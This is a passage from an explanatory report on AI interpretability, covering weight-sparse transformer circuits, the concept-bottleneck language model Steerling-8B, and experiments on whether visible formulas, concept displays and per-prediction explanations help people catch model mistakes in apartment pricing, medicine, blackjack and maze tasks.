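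The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is a good example of functional interpretability, but each circuit the team examined closely took about a day of a researcher's work.

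At the same overall loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. But if the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a wider network improves both the predictions and the circuits, because there are more possible places for the connections.

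Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They also found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best. In a comment on the work, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train special models a downside "that we put up with" for the sake of clean circuits.

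In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller and not all sparse models had it. Drori found that a circuit can look clear and still be an inaccurate description of the full model.

Circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of a sparse model people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested nonzero weights one at a time instead. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passes if this undoes at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by the deletion, and restoring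 the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25%. A rule can't cover more than half of the text, and its average score has to hold up on ten fresh samples.

By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were robustly interpretable in the OpenAI model, 9.6% in a second sparse model, and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second. So sparsity helps a lot, but the method found no short description for most of the nonzero weights even in the sparse models. Where it did find one, the description is a rule for when the weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

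How much accuracy a network loses seems to depend on how much of it has to become readable. Barez and colleagues describe methods that retrain a finished language model so that each attention head draws on only a few words, and performance stays close to the original. This makes it easier to see where information moves, but does much less to explain what the rest of the network does with it.

### A language model with named concepts

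Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs, is a full-sized language model with a concept bottleneck. It has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and it writes by filling in blanks within a block of text, whereas most language models add one word at a time. Guide Labs calls it "the first inherently interpretable language model" in its release statement, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

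The concepts sit just before the output. For each possible next piece of text, the model computes a score, which is exactly the sum of three parts:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

An automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with about 33,000 named concepts. The model learned roughly 100,000 more on its own, and the remainder holds whatever neither group captures. In the finished model, at most 160 concepts contribute to any one score. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and strengthen or weaken a concept.

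*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares Steerling with open models of similar size that, according to the paper, used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The second column below averages a different set of benchmarks from the first and gives results after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests.

| Model | Average of 7 benchmarks, base model | Average of 6 benchmarks, after instruction tuning |
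|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average is about 11% below the mean of its rivals, which roughly fits the paper's claim that it comes within 10% of them. After instruction tuning, the gap is about 26%. The two base models that Steerling outscored both date from 2023.

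It's unclear how much of the gap is due to the concepts. LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling, since it has the same number of parameters and also works by filling in blanks. The two are almost level on a test of everyday common sense (70.5 for LLaDA, 70.3 for Steerling), but LLaDA scores far higher on school mathematics (70.3 to 44.4). Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to training text with too little mathematics and code and to a schedule that blanked out too many words, neither of which is related to interpretability.

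A fairer test is to train the same network on the same text with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for smaller models over a thousandfold range of compute, and report that the module makes the network worse by a small amount that stays the same with scale. This is better evidence than the table, but the fitted trends are uncertain. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling, which makes the small concept models look worse and exaggerates how fast concept models improve with scale. Steerling's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 the trend predicted.

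Users also get less in exchange than the word "interpretable" suggests. Concepts account for about 88% of the output scores, but that figure includes both named concepts and discovered ones, which don't come with human labels. The team kept the remainder because smaller models performed much worse without it in trials, although Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Leakage is a problem here too. To limit it, the team gave the model the correct concept labels for part of its training, but by the end the model had to rely on its own predictions.

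Turning concepts up changes what Steerling writes. A language model judged the results for 72 random concepts and gave them a combined score of 1.15 out of 2 for fluency and how strongly the concept came through. With an earlier version, naming and describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

All these models are small by current standards. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 500 times as many, for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The developers of today's leading models rarely publish such figures but are unlikely to use fewer. The weight-sparse models are smaller still, with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A later project, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and found neurons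 for grammar and characters' states but none for abstract reasoning.

Steerling's approach looks much easier to scale up. Madsen and colleagues calculate that, with the same list of concepts, the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, so it might reduce accuracy very little. But the network that determines which concepts are present would make up the rest, and it would be as hard to interpret as it is now.

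## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a model works?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with the apartment formula, involving 3,800 people in total, and published the results in 2021. In three of the four, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes than people who could not. The researchers had expected that seeing how the model worked would help people notice its errors. They preregistered every experiment, meaning they wrote down their hypotheses before collecting any data.

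### The same prices in four displays

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone estimated the prices of the same Upper West Side apartments, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions from it. The researchers randomly varied only the display. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor space) or eight, including bedrooms and distance from the subway. People saw either its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, or only the predicted price. These variations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

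To keep the prices the same, the researchers built the eight-input formula around the two-input one and chose ordinary apartments on which the two agreed to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the display, not the quality of the advice. Every group could also see all eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, even if their model used only two.

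After practising on ten apartments and learning their sale prices, people went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would say, then saw its price, then gave their own estimate of the sale price. This produced three measures:

- Simulation error is the gap between the model's price and the person's guess of it.
- Deviation is the gap between the model's price and the person's own estimate. On ordinary apartments, a small deviation is usually wise.
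- Correction of mistakes is the same deviation on apartments that the model badly overprices, where a large one is better.

Participants always saw the overpriced apartments last, because people tend to lose faith in a model after seeing it fail. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000 but that the two-input formula priced at $1,190,000. The other was the invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its price of $1,516,000 includes $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. Neither formula includes the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so each bathroom adds its full amount to the price however few bedrooms there are.

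### Better guesses, fewer corrections

The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error against the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
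| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better than the others at predicting the model's output (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, Cohen's d about 0.9). Here t is the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the display had no effect, and d is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread among individuals. Seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. People who saw eight predicted the model's output worse than people who saw none.

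Being able to predict the model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected people who could see the short two-input formula to stay closer to its prices than people with the eight-input black box, but found no significant difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Those with the short formula did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (d = 0.23). The short formula missed the sale prices of these ten apartments by about $178,000 on average. Every group made the model's advice worse by adjusting it, although all of them did far better than people with no model.

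People who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where F is a test statistic, like t). The effect was small (d ≈ 0.19), but it was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The two-bathroom apartment is a better test in one way, because it had a real sale price. Deviation didn't differ significantly between the displays, but people who saw coefficients made estimates further from that price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001, d about 0.36). This can happen because deviation ignores direction. Someone who thinks the apartment is worth even more than the model says has deviated without correcting the model's error. The group with no model was the most accurate on this apartment. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen.

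New York prices may have confused people who lived elsewhere, so for the second experiment the researchers divided the prices by ten, to match the rest of the country, and recruited 750 new people. They predicted in advance that seeing the coefficients would make people correct the model less, and this happened with the three-bathroom apartment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001, d about 0.34). The short visible formula was again the easiest to predict, and people again followed it no more closely than the eight-input black box.

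### Why people overlooked the bathrooms

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people priced all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model, then saw its prices and revised their own. The researchers could now measure weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

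Someone who starts at $1.1 million, sees the model's $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.25.

The planned comparison between the short visible formula and the eight-input black box again showed no significant difference (0.64 against 0.60, p = 0.205). In a broader comparison of all the visible displays with all the hidden ones, people who saw coefficients moved slightly further toward the model (p = 0.001). But in the first experiment, on ordinary apartments, people who saw coefficients stayed slightly further from it (p = 0.016). If visible coefficients affect how closely people follow a model, the effect is small and depends on the setting.

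More surprisingly, the disadvantage of seeing coefficients disappeared on the three-bathroom apartment (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847). In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe people who saw coefficients as better at correcting mistakes than in the previous two experiments, but these people were no better than people with a black box. The comparison with the earlier experiments is also loose, because the participants and procedure were different.

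The researchers offer two reasons. One is that a screen full of coefficients overloads people with information and draws their attention away from the apartment, whereas people who have already priced it themselves have looked at it carefully. The other is that people anchor on their own guess of the model's price, which was still on the screen when they set their price in the first two experiments. Those who could work out the formula had guessed high. Those with a black box had anchored on a lower guess, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

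The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and with it that anchor. It used only the two-input formula, and half of the 800 people saw a note flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers. There were two such apartments, the familiar one and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These are the average prices people gave:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
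|---|---|---|
| Model's price, as displayed | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Coefficients visible, no note | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no note | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, with note | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, with note | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the note, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, by about $110,000 on each apartment (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001, d about 0.36). With the note, there was essentially no difference on the larger apartment (p = 0.996), and the difference on the smaller one was no longer significant (p = 0.101). Anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained when people made no such guess. The note, a single sentence about the apartment, also helped more than hiding the coefficients.

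This fits information overload, but it fits other explanations too. People who understand a formula may start pricing apartments with it. In a small trial run before the third experiment, people who saw the short formula began to give first estimates close to the model's before seeing its price for that apartment. A note saying that an apartment is unusual would interrupt this habit just as well as it would redirect people's attention. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on correction, though eight coefficients should have hampered it more than two if the amount of detail were the problem. They do point out that people with eight visible coefficients were the worst at predicting the model and slightly the worst at pricing ordinary apartments. They didn't record where people looked or what people were thinking, so we can't tell from the data which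 explanation is right.

The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They also suggest warning people about unusual cases, which is harder outside the laboratory because nobody knows in advance which apartments are unusual. A second model would have to find them, and it would miss some.

### How far the apartment result reaches

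These experiments tested ordinary people on one task with one kind of model, a linear formula. The finding about mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, two in any one experiment, and the model overpriced all of them for the same reason. Anyone could spot that reason by looking at the apartment, so seeing the formula could add little. The result might be the opposite for a mistake that people can't spot by looking at a single apartment, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign.

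The researchers themselves found a flaw in the model by reading its formula. They saw that it gave too much weight to extra bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments with layouts it would misprice. They had more time, more expertise and more reason to look for a flaw than someone paid $2.50 to price twelve apartments.

Expertise alone may not be enough, though. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 119 people who work with machine learning. Those who had interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. They seem more likely to have stopped checking sooner than to have been overwhelmed by detail, since we might expect that to slow them down.

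*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to follow a better kind of interpretable model. In the experiment, 280 people predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, with help from a model much like an EBM without the pair terms. About half of them saw the model's curves. Some could only accept or reject its predictions, while others could adjust them. Being allowed to make small adjustments made people significantly more willing to use the model. Seeing the curves had a smaller effect on willingness and slightly improved accuracy, but neither effect was significant.

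That result agrees with the apartment experiments on following a model, although a study with 280 people across six conditions could easily miss a modest benefit. It provides little evidence about whether people catch mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant any. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so people can improve on a model's advice in some settings.

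### One rule in two formats

If people react to how a model looks, two displays of the same interpretable model might also lead to different decisions. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested this with a single model in two formats. One was a score function, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The other was disjunctive normal form, a list of conditions joined by "or", each of which may contain several facts joined by "and".

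The same rule can be written as a score function or in disjunctive normal form. For example, an invented loan rule written as a score function gives one point each for having a steady job, having savings and owning a home, and approves anyone with at least two points. In disjunctive normal form, the rule approves anyone who has a steady job and savings, or a steady job and a home, or savings and a home. Both versions approve the same people, and most readers would call both interpretable.

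In the experiment, people relied more on the score function and made more costly errors with it. The researchers then gave the score function non-integer coefficients, which made it look more complicated. In the loan example, the points might become 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, with a threshold of 1.9, without changing any decision. With non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the list of conditions.

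This result doesn't fit easily with the overload explanation. In the apartment experiments, extra detail on the screen seemed to stop people from noticing mistakes, but here, making the display look harder reduced people's reliance on the model. Perhaps people shown a tidy formula do the sum and accept the answer, while people shown a format that is hard to calculate with quickly go back to the case in front of them. The short apartment formula would then be a hazard because it is easy. Neither experiment was set up to test this idea, but it would explain why people can get better at predicting a model's output without getting better at catching its errors.

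*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), a companion paper by the same three researchers, compares interpretable models with a black box. It takes account of people's prior beliefs and counts reliance as excessive only when it goes beyond what their information justified. Interpretable models could still lead to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable. They conclude that transparency is "currently counterproductive" for promoting appropriate reliance. That conclusion is stronger than the apartment experiments support, because the disadvantage there disappeared when people made their own estimates first.

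The best format also depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict neural networks' outputs for wine quality and mushroom edibility. People saw a set of weights, a decision tree or both, each summarising the network as a whole. Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where they didn't. People found the tree harder to use from memory than from the screen. They were also worse at finding a change that would flip the network's output than at predicting the output.

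These results may explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights contradict each other. However, both tasks measure how well people understand the network, not whether they notice its mistakes.

### Checking a network's concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives people more to check than a list of weights, because they can compare each named concept with the image and correct any that are wrong. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps in two experiments, one with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease and one with 104 people playing blackjack.

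In the blackjack experiment, a network received a picture of the cards, computed concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. One version recommended the best move for 98.9% of its test images. The other did so for 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens in a different style. Some players saw only the recommendation, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts with sliders and watch the recommendation update.

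Players agreed with the model in 86.7% of decisions when they used the sliders, compared with 77.1% when no sliders were used. Furby and colleagues report that the increase is significant (p = 0.041, one-tailed), but the evidence is weak. Players used the sliders in only about 60 decisions, and the higher figure counts agreement with either the original recommendation or a later one, which makes agreement easier to reach. Players who used the sliders weren't significantly more accurate than those who had them and left them alone (p = 0.195). Players also chose whether to use the sliders, so even a clear difference might have been due more to differences between the players than to the sliders.

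The doctors seem to show the reverse. They judged ten images each, and the model was right on 70% of them. The doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time when they changed no concepts, and with its original answer 66% of the time when they changed some. Furby and colleagues think this suggests that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the doctors may equally have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer. Agreeing with the model 70% of the time is also only useful if they agree on the images it gets right. Doctors who used the sliders were 78.6% accurate and those who didn't were 78.0%, a negligible difference in such a small group.

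People's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but usually didn't improve the model's recommendations, except with the weaker blackjack network. Furby and colleagues suggest this is because the models weigh concepts differently from people. Leakage could have the same effect, as it can when a birdwatcher corrects the score for a beak.

The most encouraging result came from players who could see the concepts but not change them. With the better network, they chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the recommendation. With the weaker network, they did so 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.1%. The combined difference is just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which covers only improvement. A two-tailed test, which also covers harm, would roughly double the p-value and put it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each group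 had only about 13 players, so the experiment needs repeating.

Still, there is a good reason it might hold up. A player who sees that the network has read a total of 17 as 14 can reject its advice without knowing how it chooses a move, because the player can see the right total on the table. But to see that the $350,000 per bathroom is wrong for a particular apartment, a person already has to know roughly what the apartment is worth.

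## Do explanations of single predictions help people reject the wrong ones?

The apartment formula was short enough to show on a screen. Many systems that doctors and lenders use are too large for that, so developers instead attach a post-hoc explanation to each output, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a paragraph on why a drug suits a patient. The user then only has to decide whether that output is right, without having to understand the whole model.

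An explanation can change people's accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Let g be the percentage points it adds when the AI is right, and h the points it takes away when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, then:

net effect = p × g − (1 − p) × h

The gain and the loss cancel when p × g = (1 − p) × h, or p = h / (g + h). The explanation raises team accuracy when p is above this break-even accuracy and lowers it when p is below.

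If an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs, their accuracy on those outputs goes up, so h is negative. But the net effect can be positive even when h is positive too. In the invented loan example, the officer accepted 14 more of the 80 right outputs (g = 17.5) and caught 7 fewer of the 20 errors (h = 35). Break-even was therefore at a model accuracy of 67%. The model was 80% accurate, so the net effect was positive even though the officer caught fewer errors.

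### Medical students and a persuasive paragraph

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with 257 Chinese medical students. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. They divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. The AI got 73% of the questions right, and the students had scored 62% on similar questions without it.

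The table gives the average probability that students put on the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The explanations would neither help nor hurt overall if the AI were right about 44% of the time (4.9 / 11.2). At the AI's actual accuracy of 73%, they raised the students' overall accuracy by 3.3 points. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the gain would be 4.1 points (0.8 × 6.3 − 0.2 × 4.9), but the students would still be worse at rejecting its wrong answers. The explanations would then do more harm than good if a point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong mattered more than about five times as much as a point gained when it was right.

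The figure for 80% depends on g and h staying the same as the AI improves, and they may not. A better AI's remaining mistakes may be ones that people can't spot either, in which case an explanation would reduce accuracy by less. People may also check less carefully once they learn that the AI is rarely wrong.

Khanna and colleagues explain their result with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose a student starts with a 30% belief in the drug that the AI goes on to recommend. The AI is right 73% of the time and divides its errors evenly among the other four drugs, so it is about 10.8 times as likely to recommend a drug when that drug is right as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the student should multiply the odds by 10.8, which raises the belief from 30% to 82%. In the model, an explanation multiplies the odds again, by a factor that grows with how good the explanation seems and how easily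 the student is swayed. If that factor is 2, the belief rises to 90%.

But the extra factor doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right. Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model writes equally convincing paragraphs for good and bad answers. If the paragraphs for bad answers were noticeably worse, students could use them as a warning, and h might be negative.

Explanations made wrong advice more harmful to students whose first answer had favoured the right drug. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that these students began with about 80% on the right drug. Wrong advice lowered this to 35.7% without an explanation and to 21.3% with one, so the advice alone caused most of the drop and the explanation added another 14 points. When the AI agreed with these students on the right drug, the explanation helped by only 0.6 points. For them, the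 AI would therefore have to be right 96% of the time for the explanation's benefit to offset its harm.

By contrast, explanations helped students whose first answer was wrong. When the recommendation was correct, their accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy by only 1.3 points. Explanations would therefore help these students overall if more than about 9% of recommendations were correct. But a hospital can't show explanations only to them, because nobody knows at the time whose first answer is right.

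Some students saw a single recommendation from the AI, while others saw two drugs with percentages that showed its uncertainty, such as 70% and 30%. Without explanations, the percentages seemed to help when the AI was wrong. Students who saw them put 18.2% on the right drug, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. Explanations lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make explanations more harmful, since the loss was 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. But the difference between those losses is only about one standard error, and students who saw a single recommendation had less accuracy to lose.

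### Who has a right answer to lose?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation and two very different groups of users. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by a language model that could also process images.

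| Display | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These changes are measured from people's accuracy without AI, so the effect of an explanation is the difference from the top row. For the written explanation, g is 4.8 and h is 6.5, so it raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time, so people were most accurate overall with the written explanation, even though it lowered their accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Each display that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The differences in overall accuracy between displays were not significant,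 but the extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

The written explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and anyone could see it in the photograph. Participants without medical training had no way of knowing that some harmless moles are asymmetric too.

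Xu and colleagues' second experiment, with 153 primary care doctors, looks much more reassuring. The doctors typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. AI help raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions hardly changed that accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. The researchers conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors from the AI's errors.

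That may be true, but the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen far even if they had followed every wrong prediction. Also, a doctor who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but chose a different wrong one would get the same score as a doctor who accepted the AI's.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more. On one measure, participants counted as "deferential" if they got photographs right only when the AI did, and this was more common among students than doctors (p = 0.037). But people who know less dermatology are less likely to get the photographs that are hardest for the AI right, whether or not they defer to it. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against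 72.5%).

The two papers seem to disagree about who is most at risk. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could gain most from AI are often those it is most likely to mislead. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues found the largest losses among students who were more accurate than average but unsure of themselves. With explanations, these students lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right, so they would lose slightly overall if the AI were right 73% of the time. Less accurate students who were sure of themselves gained 9.9 points.

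Both can be right, because h depends on how often people would have had the right answer without the explanation and how easily they give it up after seeing the explanation. Novices may be easier to persuade, but they have fewer right answers to give up than skilled people with doubts. The doctors in the dermatology experiment had too few right answers to give up for a drop in accuracy to reveal much about their judgment.

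### Explanations that give the mistake away

A language model's argument for a wrong answer may hide the mistake, but some explanations make mistakes visible. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study of 457 hospital clinicians. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 didn't.

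The biased model's explanations highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by just over 11 points from the level without AI when they saw no explanation, and by about 9 points when they saw one. Because the fall was slightly larger without explanations, it would be misleading to say that they caused the 9-point fall. Comparing the two groups gives an h of about −2, meaning that explanations may have helped a little. But each group gave just under 700 answers on the biased cases, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. If clinicians had recognised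 the irrelevant highlights and disregarded the predictions, their accuracy should have returned to roughly its level without AI, but it remained about 9 points lower.

The heat maps in the dermatology experiment had similarly small effects, with a g of 0.9 and an h of 0.7. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple display of the facts that had most affected the suggestion had no further influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations didn't predict whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

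Written explanations seem to affect people more. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with text explanations, visual explanations, both, or neither. Text explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. Explanations that were themselves correct misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and explanations with many mistakes made people less accurate when it was right.

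This is a problem for the idea that people can judge an answer by the reasons given for it. An explanation might correctly describe a shadow on the lung that the AI has attributed to the wrong disease. A doctor who confirms that the description is accurate may then trust the diagnosis more. Even an explanation that perfectly reflects how the AI reached its answer could mislead in this way.

### Why the averages looked better

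Earlier research often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people using it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone in any of the eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues compared.

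Because p was high in these studies, almost anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised team accuracy, as it did for the loan officer. The dermatology experiment with lay people also had a high p, since the AI was correct on 83.3% of the participants' photographs, while participants with AI help averaged 75.8%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. People then gain nothing over working alone by accepting every AI answer, and do best by combining the AI's judgment with their own. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation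 highlighted the words that had influenced the answer, and for the logic questions it was a written argument.

Teams of people and AI beat both the AI alone and people alone in every condition, so people corrected some of the AI's mistakes. Explanations didn't significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Comparing explanations with a confidence score is a stricter test than comparing them with no information, because a confidence score is usually easy to provide and quick to read.

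A single explanation might have failed because it presented only one side. In a small trial with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues compared highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer with highlighting the evidence for both answers in different colours. With one-sided highlights, a person could read a glowing first sentence, accept "positive" and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting both sides reduced the harm when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlights.

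The researchers then designed an adaptive version for the main experiment. It explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and gave both sides when it wasn't. This makes sense if low confidence is a sign of likely errors, but it didn't significantly improve the joint accuracy of people and the AI either. It also can't help when the AI is confidently wrong, because people then see only the case for the wrong answer.

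### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. On harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation than without one, but on easy mazes they accepted about as many.

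Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. They can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no work, or do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. In a simplified version of this account, checking pays when:

R × (1 − p) × d > c

Here R is the reward for a right answer, p is how often the person thinks the AI is right, d is the chance that checking will turn a wrong answer into a right one, and c is how much the person would pay to avoid the effort of checking. Suppose a right answer earns $1, the person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking fixes 90% of errors. Checking is then worth 18 cents on average. A person who would pay 30 cents to avoid solving the maze will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation makes checking so much easier that the same person would pay only 5 cents to avoid it, they will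 check.

A drawn route could do this for a maze. A person looking for the exit alone may have to explore many dead ends, but to check a proposed route they only need to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The route saves more work on harder mazes and little on easy ones, which fits the lack of a difference on easy mazes.

In the other studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand and when right answers paid more. People also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. Overreliance in these experiments therefore looks more like a choice that depends on effort and rewards than a fixed human weakness.

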